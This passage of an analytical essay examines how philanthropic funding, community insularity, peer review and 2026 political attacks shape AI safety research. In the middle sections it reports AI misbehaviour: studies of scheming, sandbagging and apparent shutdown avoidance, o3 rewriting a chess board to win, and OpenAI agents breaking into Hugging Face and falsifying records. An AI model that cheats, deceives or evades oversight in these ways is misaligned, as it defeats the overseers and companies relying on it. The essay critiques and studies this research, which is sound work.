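It is harder to tell how far such calls alter the research. An applicant may only rewrite the first page of a project she had planned anyway. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suspects something stronger in the case of mechanistic interpretability. As Transformer reports, he has called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of Anthropic and to associated grantmakers. He may be right, but students also like the subject, and it needs less computing power than training a large model. The clearest case of a funder setting a topic comes from outside effective altruism. In its early days the Future of Humanity Institute had to do research related to insurance because the reinsurer Amlin paid for part of its work. (Sandberg found it fascinating.)

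The most serious worry is that funding might change what researchers conclude. A laboratory that depends on a renewal might play down a result its donor would dislike, even if nobody asked it to. The Berkeley forecast shows how this could happen, because the funder intended to judge the centre's reputation partly by asking its own advisers. But there is little evidence of this in academic AI safety. Campos and Schiff reconstruct who paid for what but don't compare the findings of funded and unfunded researchers, so their history is much better evidence that funding affects the choice of projects than that it affects conclusions.

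Some examples, however, show that funded academics could dissent. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied effective altruism's question of how to do the most good, employed David Thorstad while he published his arguments against the astronomical value of reducing existential risk. Its list of papers includes his *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*. Open Philanthropy also gave the University of Ottawa $174,112 for events at which researchers try to replicate one another's published studies. Dissent is harder for experimenters who need the donor's money to run their next experiment than for philosophers, who need little money to publish an unwelcome argument.

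A funder's opinions matter more in AI safety than in most fields because they are hard to test. An environmental charity can measure carbon dioxide or count birds, but nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen. Grantmakers therefore use indirect signs of progress, and Campos and Schiff point out that which signs they choose depends on what they already believe about the danger. Some approaches have only a few dozen researchers, all relying on the same few donors. If those donors wrongly back or drop an approach, there may be nobody left to show the mistake.

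### A dominant donor with ties to the companies

Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics within effective altruism say this helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps slightly later, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say in how the company approached safety.

The defence that OpenAI's grant made little difference is plausible, since its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges. But the same reasoning implies that a grant makes a great deal of difference when no other money is available. The grant to Russell's centre therefore probably changed more than OpenAI's, though it was less than a fifth as large.

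Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. So did the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A donor who wants AI companies to behave safely might therefore also stand to gain, or see a charity gain, when those companies do well. Campos and Schiff compare this with environmental activists who are close friends with oil executives, and worry that such ties make organisations reluctant to fund anything too hostile to the industry.

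The safety research that professors do isn't especially hostile to the industry, so this worry applies more to campaigns to stop AI development than to a grant to study monitoring. It would matter in a university if, say, a team proposed to show that a company's main safety method doesn't work. The case of Redwood Research is somewhat reassuring. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents and published findings that embarrassed the company, and Coefficient Giving has since boasted of the connection.

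Most of the grants are public, as defenders also point out, and outsiders use the records. Longterm Wiki, for example, checked its copy against more than 2,700 entries. But some grants are not listed, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* couldn't find out how much Coefficient Giving had spent on AI safety through them. Disclosure also helps readers spot a possible bias, but it doesn't show whether the bias exists.

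The best defence of the early grants is that hardly anyone else was funding this research, though that defence weakens as other funding arrives. In 2016 a professor who refused the money might have had to choose another subject, and the field is probably larger and better because of the grants. Transformer reports that federal agencies still have limited interest in alignment research.

### Money from elsewhere

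The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares the main private donors. Many of its figures are estimates, and some money may appear twice because funders give to one another. These are the six largest by expected spending in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Main donor invested in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million | Depends on the donor |
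| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Main donor invested in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Founder invested in Anthropic |

Coefficient Giving's grants more than double from 2025 to 2026, but its share of the list's total falls from almost three-quarters to a little over half, so the field is becoming less dependent on it. Of these six funders, only the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences are clearly outside effective altruism and the rationalist community. Their combined share rises from about 2 per cent to 15 per cent, and nearly all of the increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation. A researcher who wants to avoid effective altruists' money may therefore end up applying to the OpenAI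 Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI, the company she studies.

Schmidt Sciences matters more to professors than its place in the table suggests, because it concentrates on academic research. Its $10 million in 2025 went to 27 projects, an average of $370,000 each, which is about the size of Waterloo's grant. If a tenth of Coefficient Giving's $351 million went to universities that year, they got about three and a half times as much from it as from Schmidt Sciences, a far narrower gap than the one between the two funders' totals. Schmidt Sciences also funds work that makes AI more capable and more useful to science, so its interest in safety doesn't come from ranking the world's problems and putting AI safety first.

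Companies also support academics directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announces grants from an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, which companies and philanthropies started together. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, reviewers chose one recent group of projects from more than 100 proposals. Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, the University of Illinois is testing the hacking risks of agents that operate a computer, and the University of Toronto is studying how AI agents punish one another for breaking rules. An effective altruist funder could have chosen any of these projects, since companies that sell AI agents now share the worry about dangerous agents with people who think about the far future.

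Government money would be the best test of independence, since a public agency has no stake in a company and doesn't belong to a movement. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme awarded $10.9 million in 2023, but Open Philanthropy supplied part of the money, so it is hard to say whether the agency would have offered it then on its own. The programme funded research on designing learning systems that stay safe in unforeseen conditions, a problem familiar to engineers of aircraft and power stations. The NSF used its usual reviewers, and professors could apply without knowing anything about effective altruism.

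Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million for researchers in universities and elsewhere. The funding is partly private, with partners including Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Founders Pledge thinks political backing for Britain's AI safety work has weakened, and gave a think tank $100,000 to help defend it.

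Donors inside the movement also change their plans. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, have decided to close it. A new Transformative AI Fund will do much of the same work. Such a change may force a student between grants to take a job, though a professor can probably wait it out.

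## The charge that the community is insular and its priorities narrow

Researchers, as well as donors, might bias one another's work on AI safety. Critics say that the people who worry about advanced AI judge one another's work when outsiders should, and that they have settled on the wrong problems. Either complaint could be true without the other, because a closed group can still choose an important problem, and even excellent referees may not keep a field from spending decades on a trivial one.

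### Who checks the work

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues made the complaint about insularity in a 2024 study of AI safety's "epistemic culture" in the journal First Monday. They describe an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing and judging knowledge. They argue that its members sustain it through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

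A computer science student could join a campus club, read *Superintelligence*, decide to work on reducing the risks of AI and take a job building language models. She could do all this, and read papers on the community's forums in her spare time, without ever asking an outsider whether the arguments were any good.

These activities could reinforce one another. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. A donor reads the forecast and offers a prize for research on the danger, the winners post alarming results on a forum, and the forecaster reads them and raises the estimate to 15 per cent. Everyone has behaved sensibly, but if the results were wrong, nobody had much reason to find out. Large prizes of this sort have been offered. In WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru pointed to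 a safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards and sponsorship from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. She wrote that she had not seen such a sum in any academic discipline.

Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, string theory, where people also train one another's students and review one another's grants. They also don't claim that the community's beliefs are false. The notice for Ahmed's talk at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, says only that evaluating the community's claims to knowledge requires understanding how it fuses them with moral convictions.

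Celia Ford reported for Transformer on how closely people in the field live and work together. She thought it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without a handful of close friends, coworkers and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a new research team, told her it was "so much easier" to take on somebody he already knew than to vet a stranger. University departments have similar ties, and academics often marry each other, but a department doesn't usually share a neighbourhood with its main donors and the companies it studies.

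Many of these researchers publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Being paid to do alignment research isn't enough. On LessWrong, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution, and users with more standing cast stronger votes. These rules keep out many poor posts, but they also let people whose earlier posts the community liked decide which posts deserve attention. In a survey of LessWrong's members, 63.9 per cent favoured consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results.

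### Whether peer review would help

In most sciences, an editor sends a paper to experts who may dislike its conclusions. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, has written about why safety researchers outside universities often avoid peer review, and Ford lists the reasons they gave Krueger. They said that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they are too busy and nobody wants to. The first reason comes close to defining insularity, and none of them is a defence of the forums.

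Defenders have better reasons for posting research on forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and enough overworked academics have used ChatGPT to do it that ICML, another major conference, condemned the practice. Mainstream machine-learning researchers also post their papers online before review. On the forums, authors can get detailed, good-faith objections very quickly.

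Academics were also slow to offer anything better. Naomi Saphra of Harvard told Transformer that academics viewed AI safety much as people view somebody who wants to convert them. Safety researchers who expected referees to dismiss their subject had little reason to submit papers, so the referees saw little to change their minds.

These are good reasons not to wait for peer review, but they don't justify skipping it, since an author can post a paper and then submit it. Ignoring academic venues has also done the field some harm. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

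Forum debate can catch errors, as when a reader spotted the mistaken forecast in Hazem's calculation of the value of safety work. But that error made AI look less dangerous, so people who worry about AI were likely to notice it. They might have taken longer to notice an error that made AI look more dangerous, and outside referees would be most useful for catching errors of that kind.

### Chimpanzees and scheming models

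*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (2025), gives the most detailed account of what such errors might look like. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Other researchers reported similar feats. They lived with their animals, wrote down the most impressive signs and seldom asked how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace had hoped to take his chimpanzee Nim to the jungle as an interpreter, but he recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.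 Nim's "sentences" included one of 16 signs that only asked for an orange. After Terrace published, the field lost its funding.

Summerfield and colleagues think that some scheming research has the same faults: it leans on anecdotes, lacks proper control conditions and describes models in terms that suit people better. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, experimenters told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. That may show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, researchers gave a model conflicting orders, such as to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down, and described its wavering as an attempt to avoid shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert and then letting it learn that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result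 reflects conflicting orders rather than an attempt to survive.

They don't think all the results can be explained away like this. They accept, for instance, that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games. DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8 per cent. They also say they are asking for rigour because they take the risks seriously.

Summerfield and colleagues give a partly social explanation for the faults. As far as they could see, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had been through formal peer review. Most were written by a small, overlapping set of people who belonged to "a tight-knit community" and thought that superhuman AI might arrive soon, so Summerfield and colleagues see a continuing risk of groupthink. Anyone can check the methodological faults, but the social explanation is more of a guess, because weak controls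 are common in young fields, including those whose researchers don't get along. The AI Security Institute also studies these dangers itself, so the criticism came from people who share the concern, which wouldn't happen in a thoroughly closed community.

The comparison with ape-language research now holds only in part. The evidence for ape language disappeared when Terrace counted, but investigators who counted what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face still found misbehaviour. The objection to contrived scenarios mostly fails here, because nobody had written a story inviting the agents to attack. However, some of their tasks were impossible by mistake, which put them under a kind of pressure that experimenters used to apply on purpose.

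The objection to describing models as if they were people still has some force, because the records show what the agents did and wrote, and investigators have to infer from that what the agents wanted. The investigators who made that inference also belonged to the circle that Summerfield and colleagues had in mind. Ajeya Cotra had worked for Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt's employer receives money from it. This doesn't cast doubt on the break-in, but it would be good for people with no stake in the theory to read the same records.

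Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University wants to make outside checks routine. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification and an explicit account of remaining uncertainty. Journals, funders and laboratories would rate research at one of three levels on each principle. A separate disclosure scale would let authors withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details without hiding everything. Navaie stresses that a good score wouldn't certify any AI system as safe.

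In a pilot, Navaie scored ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that do so could be as high as 28 per cent. The test is also hard to pass, since the first paper to report a result can't cite a replication of it, though its authors could have asked for an audit. It would be more informative to check two years later whether anyone had tried to reproduce the results, and to do the same for ordinary machine-learning papers.

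### Whether the field chose the wrong problems

Some critics object to the questions that safety researchers ask, and better referees wouldn't satisfy them. Gebru made this objection in her WIRED article and developed it in a joint paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, which *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) reaches a milder conclusion with a different argument.

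| Critics | Claim about where the ideas came from | Claim about what the ideas do |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Rich donors and effective altruist careers advice spread the fear of an AI apocalypse | Their money drove a race to build large models, which harm marginalised people now |
| Gebru and Torres | The ideal of superhuman AI descends from transhumanism and, through it, from eugenics | The ideal drives the race, keeps old prejudices alive and can excuse extreme acts |
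| Lazar and Nelson | None | A purely technical agenda can't deal with the dangers of advanced AI |

Gebru's premises are that donors with ties to effective altruism have put large sums into AI, that research priorities follow funding, that the companies these donors backed built ever larger models in the name of safety, and that those models spread hateful text and disinformation. She had reason to care about the last point because, by her own account, she lost her job at Google over a paper warning about large language models.

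The second premise is broadly right, since grants have clearly affected which professors can expand their work. The third fits Anthropic, which had raised $704 million, most of it from effective altruist billionaires, according to Gebru. It fits OpenAI less well. Her evidence is that two of its founding backers, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, had spoken at effective altruism conferences, but people speak at conferences for many reasons. The argument is also much weaker against universities. A professor who studies how to detect lying models didn't start the race, although she may contribute to it if her methods make the models easier to sell.

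Another common complaint is that worry about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming today. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap!*. Its strength depends on where the money and people would otherwise have gone. A donor who compares causes might have bought bednets instead, in which case researchers studying biased hiring software have lost nothing. They do lose when a doctoral student switches from studying bias to studying extinction risk. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics at twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025, so neither field dominated, at least in peer-reviewed work.

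Gebru and Torres criticize a whole family of movements, for which Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres thinks these movements share members and a vision of the future in which technology lets trillions of "posthumans" spread through space, with superhuman AI as the quickest way there. On the movements' origins, Torres points out that the transhumanist Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society, and that Nick Bostrom once listed among the existential risks the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children. Torres also argues that if the future contains almost unlimited value, nearly anything might seem permissible to protect it.

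Torres gets some of the history wrong by describing effective altruism as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics. Torres dates rationalism from the founding of LessWrong in 2009, but GiveWell was already two years old by then, and Singer's argument about famine is far older. The two movements later grew together, but effective altruism wasn't an offshoot of rationalism.

Grouping the movements also makes it harder to say what effect the ideology has. The group includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks slowing it down is wrong. If both men hold the same beliefs, those beliefs can't by themselves explain the AI race. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the two share assumptions that outsiders may not notice, just as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. But Brennan objects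 that Torres often treats anyone who accepts one of the beliefs as accepting them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Globaia, which has published a guide to the joint paper, likewise notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds every view, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race.

Torres's worry about extreme acts deserves more attention. A project that does much less good than bednets for people alive today can look far better once future people are counted, and it isn't obvious where someone who trusts such calculations should stop. Brennan says that effective altruists and rationalists therefore talk about "getting off the crazy train", and that they struggle to find a principled place to do so. But Brennan finds little evidence that they have acted on their wilder thought experiments, and notes that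 much of what Torres objects to, such as fundraising and advising governments, is normal for a social movement. Bankman-Fried's fraud complicates this defence, though Brennan points out that the movement condemned it.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argue that only a sociotechnical approach, one that studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it, can limit the dangers of advanced AI. Their argument doesn't depend on anybody's intellectual ancestry. For example, a program may detect benefit fraud very accurately and still ruin people if the welfare office cuts off everyone it flags and allows no appeal, a problem that no improvement to the program would fix.

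The word "only" sounds too strong, because no institution could supervise a system that hides its aims unless somebody finds a way to detect those aims. But Lazar and Nelson can accept this, since a sociotechnical approach includes technical work and their premise is that such work isn't enough. The Hugging Face break-in supports that premise. The agents behaved badly, but OpenAI had also given them impossible tasks and failed to isolate them, which were organisational failures.

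The main reply is that broadening the word "safety" mixes up different problems. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans need different names. Others feared that if safety came to include diversity, conservatives would dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Nelson answered that safety had always had a broad meaning and that others were trying to narrow it. Separate names would do little harm unless they decided funding, so that a good project on surveillance lost to a poor one on extinction because it was filed under ethics. For roughly this reason, Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to judge all work on the harms of AI on its merits.

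### When an idea's origin counts against it

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Ronald Fisher, who developed much of the statistics behind modern drug trials, was a eugenicist. His eugenics doesn't make the results of a drug trial false, because anybody can check the method without relying on him.

An idea's origin does matter when we can't check the idea and have to trust the people who hold it. Suppose we think some danger has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and then learn that a community believes in it. If its members would believe in a real danger 90 per cent of the time and in an imaginary one only 10 per cent of the time, our estimate should rise to 90 per cent. If they tend to pick up beliefs from their friends, and would still believe in a real danger 90 per cent of the time but in an imaginary one 80 per cent of the time, our estimate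 should rise only to 53 per cent. Their belief would then be almost no evidence that the danger is real, though it still wouldn't be evidence that the danger is imaginary.

So how much the origins of research matter depends on the kind of research. Readers can check Conitzer's work on the Traveler's Dilemma without knowing who paid for it. A forecaster's 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is largely a judgement, so it is fair to ask how she reached it and whom she talks to. Experiments fall between the two, because others can rerun the code, but the experimenter chose the scenario and the words that describe the result.

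An idea's history can also suggest where to look for an inherited assumption. Someone who hears that an argument descends from eugenics has reason to ask whether it treats some people's lives as worth more than others'. The passage in which Bostrom worries about the fertility of less talented people invites that objection, which a critic can make by citing the passage itself. Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI don't rank lives in this way, so the objection doesn't apply to them, whatever other flaws they may have.

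The same rule applies to Gebru's arguments. The person who posted her article on the EA Forum proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement. One reader thought that rebutting such "hit-pieces" would waste time. Another wrote that Gebru had made a good case about harms to marginalised communities, and that the best answer would be to work on those harms. The second reader was right about the logic, because Gebru's opinion of effective altruists doesn't affect whether language models spread disinformation.

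Defenders of the field can best answer criticism of its origins by pointing out that some of the events it feared have now happened. Gebru called the apocalypse hypothetical in 2022, and it still is. But by the end of July 2026, AI agents had escaped from test environments, falsified records and worked together to attack another company, much as people who had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky had expected. This is good evidence that the field was right to study such behaviour early. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, and no evidence that biased software matters less than it did.

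### Two fields that seldom write together

Researchers have started to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one side. If those who worked on only one side had chosen partners at random, about half of collaborations would have done so.

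The connections between the two sides depend on a small number of people. Five per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links. Removing the 400 best-connected authors, about one in eleven, cuts the share of collaborations between the two sides from 17 to 9 per cent.

The gap is real, but the 83 per cent figure exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' stayed on their own side. Those two figures give exactly 83.1 per cent overall if every collaboration is safety with safety, ethics with ethics or safety with ethics. That classification has no category for authors who do both, although 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 per cent, had a mixed record. People also tend to write with others in their own laboratory, so it would help to know the figure for two neighbouring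 fields whose researchers are not in dispute. Roytburg and Miller identified safety papers by their vocabulary, so the study provides little evidence about effective altruists in particular.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. Ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and harms that had already occurred, while safety researchers concentrated on risks that more capable systems might bring. Both worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The sampling may have exaggerated the difference. The ethics papers came from two conferences, but safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, so most of the safety papers came from the websites of selected laboratories and individuals.

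Some of the distance between the two fields is about method. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers from both fields, most of them academics, and interviewed 17. Technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than the others did and worked across disciplines less often. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the divide is probably wider among researchers who don't attend.

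Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the two sides start with problems they already share, through joint attempts to make models misbehave, jointly designed tests and workshops where people argue out their differences. They don't expect the sides to agree about morality or politics. Both sides, for example, need to see how a model reached its answer. An ethics researcher may want a bank to explain why it refused a loan, and a safety researcher may want to know whether a model is lying. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared research programmes and venues. Shared venues alone may not do much, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people can attend the same conference for years and talk past each other.

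### How to recognise groupthink

People who agree because they have weighed the evidence can look the same from outside as people who agree because their friends do. Telling them apart requires finding out what would change their minds. Counting the people who agree won't do this, and neither will showing that they are friends, since people who reach the same conclusion often become friends afterwards.

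An experiment could test whether safety researchers judge a study's methods by its results. Some would read a report of a study in which a model schemes, and others would read the same report, except that the model does not scheme. The methods are identical, so their ratings should be too. More flaws found in the methods of the reassuring version would show that the results had affected the ratings. It would be fair to give ethics researchers a similar test, using reports of hiring software that does or doesn't discriminate.

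A second test would compare researchers' private estimates of the danger with the estimates they give after discussing it as a group. If the estimates moved towards those of the most senior person in the room and nobody had offered a new argument, that would be deference. To limit such deference, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field to answer from their own understanding. Asked about the community's mistakes, some named insularity and too little independent thought. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but their answers are some evidence against groupthink, because people caught up in it don't usually point it out.

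Existing evidence suggests that there is little groupthink about how large the danger is. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely about the probability of catastrophe, and effective altruists are split over longtermism. Yoshua Bengio became worried late and from outside the community, though he then read what it had written. Groupthink is more likely in the assumptions that both sides of these disputes share, like those Brennan describes Republicans and Democrats as sharing. Ford mentions one possible example, the long-standing claim on LessWrong that AI systems will be "rational agents".

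The strongest sign of insularity would be a belief that no result could weaken. Navaie writes that passing a safety test may itself be evidence of deception, because an advanced system could hide its unsafe behaviour. That can be true of a particular model. But if failing a test makes us think a model more dangerous, passing it has to make us think it less dangerous, even if only slightly. A researcher who becomes more worried whatever the result has made a mistake in probability, and a colleague who shares her worry may not point it out.

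## Political attacks and academics' distance from the label

Scholars who call AI safety insular point to the field's friendships and grants, and mostly want outsiders to check its research. In 2025 and 2026, allies of President Donald Trump pointed to the same friendships and grants to persuade Americans that they could ignore the field's warnings.

### How a charity movement became a political target

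In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, suggested that some advocates of AI safety were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made similar remarks that week. According to Zeff's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025), AI safety groups took the remarks as an attempt to intimidate them.

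A month later Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said effective altruist billionaires had built with $1 billion. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, the Fortune journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules for advanced AI, and argued that much of their money came from a few donors, above all Dustin Moskovitz.

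In September 2026, President Trump joined the attacks. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic on 8 September and that four days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies and governments to "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. Trump replied that the danger was a hoax. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he predicted that the people raising the alarm would turn out to be working for others who did not have America's interests in mind.

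The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The department also had a reason to be annoyed with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes.

Later that month a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. AFP described it as a White House memo, but *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author is a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. The memo says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families". It calls a set of ties around Amodei "The Anthropic knot". His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to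 Holden Karnofsky. Neither sibling identifies as an effective altruist. The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, though Curi and Caputo note that it doesn't directly connect these with Amodei.

Effective altruism is a convenient political target. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a survey in which 70 per cent of the movement's members leaned left, and they see the attacks as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. They also cite a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A movement that campaigns for shrimp welfare is easier to mock than a majority of the public.

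Trump's own side was divided. According to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, his chief of staff and his Treasury secretary pressed for more government scrutiny of AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, asked him to require government approval of the most powerful models before release.

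### When four voices are really one

There is a serious argument behind the insults. Suppose a senator hears from a professor, a testing organisation, a think tank and a journalist that AI could escape human control. If the same donor supports all four, and they first met the idea in the same student clubs, she has heard something closer to one opinion than four independent ones. Even if nobody lied to her, she would be right to give the warning less weight than she would give four unconnected experts, and to want to know about the donor.

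The ties this argument relies on are real. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* says that Coefficient Giving's founders and many of its early employees were sympathetic to effective altruism. Weiss-Blatt's figure of $1 billion is roughly right. Open Philanthropy had put about $330 million into AI by 2023, and its successor's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add $519 million, for a total of nearly $850 million from a single funder.

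METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, grew out of an organisation whose head, Paul Christiano, had once shared a house with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) argues that METR therefore can't be a neutral judge of Anthropic. Neutrality is a fair thing to question in any auditor. METR's embarrassing findings about OpenAI don't show that it is neutral towards Anthropic, because the two companies are rivals.

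The Horizon Institute places fellows in government offices. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that two of the institute's senior figures came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The centre's founder, Jason Matheny, is well known among effective altruists. An official who sees "Georgetown" on a CV might not think to ask about ties to the movement, and it would be reasonable to tell her about them.

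Sacks goes further and calls the donors' spending "propaganda money", but Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, and her map includes university laboratories. A grant for a doctoral student who tests whether models lie would count towards such a total just as an advertising campaign would. Sacks argued that the money had changed public opinion, citing polling in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in so many ways that we can't infer the donors' effect from that gap.

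Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied in 2025 that most people feared cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. That reply looks dated given the 63 per cent poll. But the poll came after AI agents had attacked a real company and Coxon's post had drawn more than 100 million views. Those events are an obvious explanation for the fear besides the donors.

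The ties also don't mean that anyone coordinated the warnings. If 80 per cent of the people qualified to investigate the Hugging Face break-in had some tie to effective altruism, three of them picked at random would all have a tie about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If a conspiracy had picked them, all three would have a tie every time. Finding three investigators with ties should therefore raise our confidence in a conspiracy only modestly, for example from 10 per cent to 18 per cent.

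Many of the network maps are weaker evidence than this, because their makers started with people calling for a slowdown and then looked for connections. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, recalls that as people traced the money, effective altruism "kept popping up among the ringleaders". Testing whether the ties explain the warnings would also require counting the worried researchers who have no such ties, and there are probably many of them.

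A test of the conspiracy theory came in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of a "reckless attempt to amass power". Its signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, a founder of Resolution, the alignment organisation to which Coefficient Giving committed $160 million. In Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that nonprofit announced that it had signed too. If Moskovitz, himself an investor in Anthropic, were paying for a network to serve the company, it would be serving him badly. (The signatories may still share assumptions about AI, which is what the senator should worry about.)

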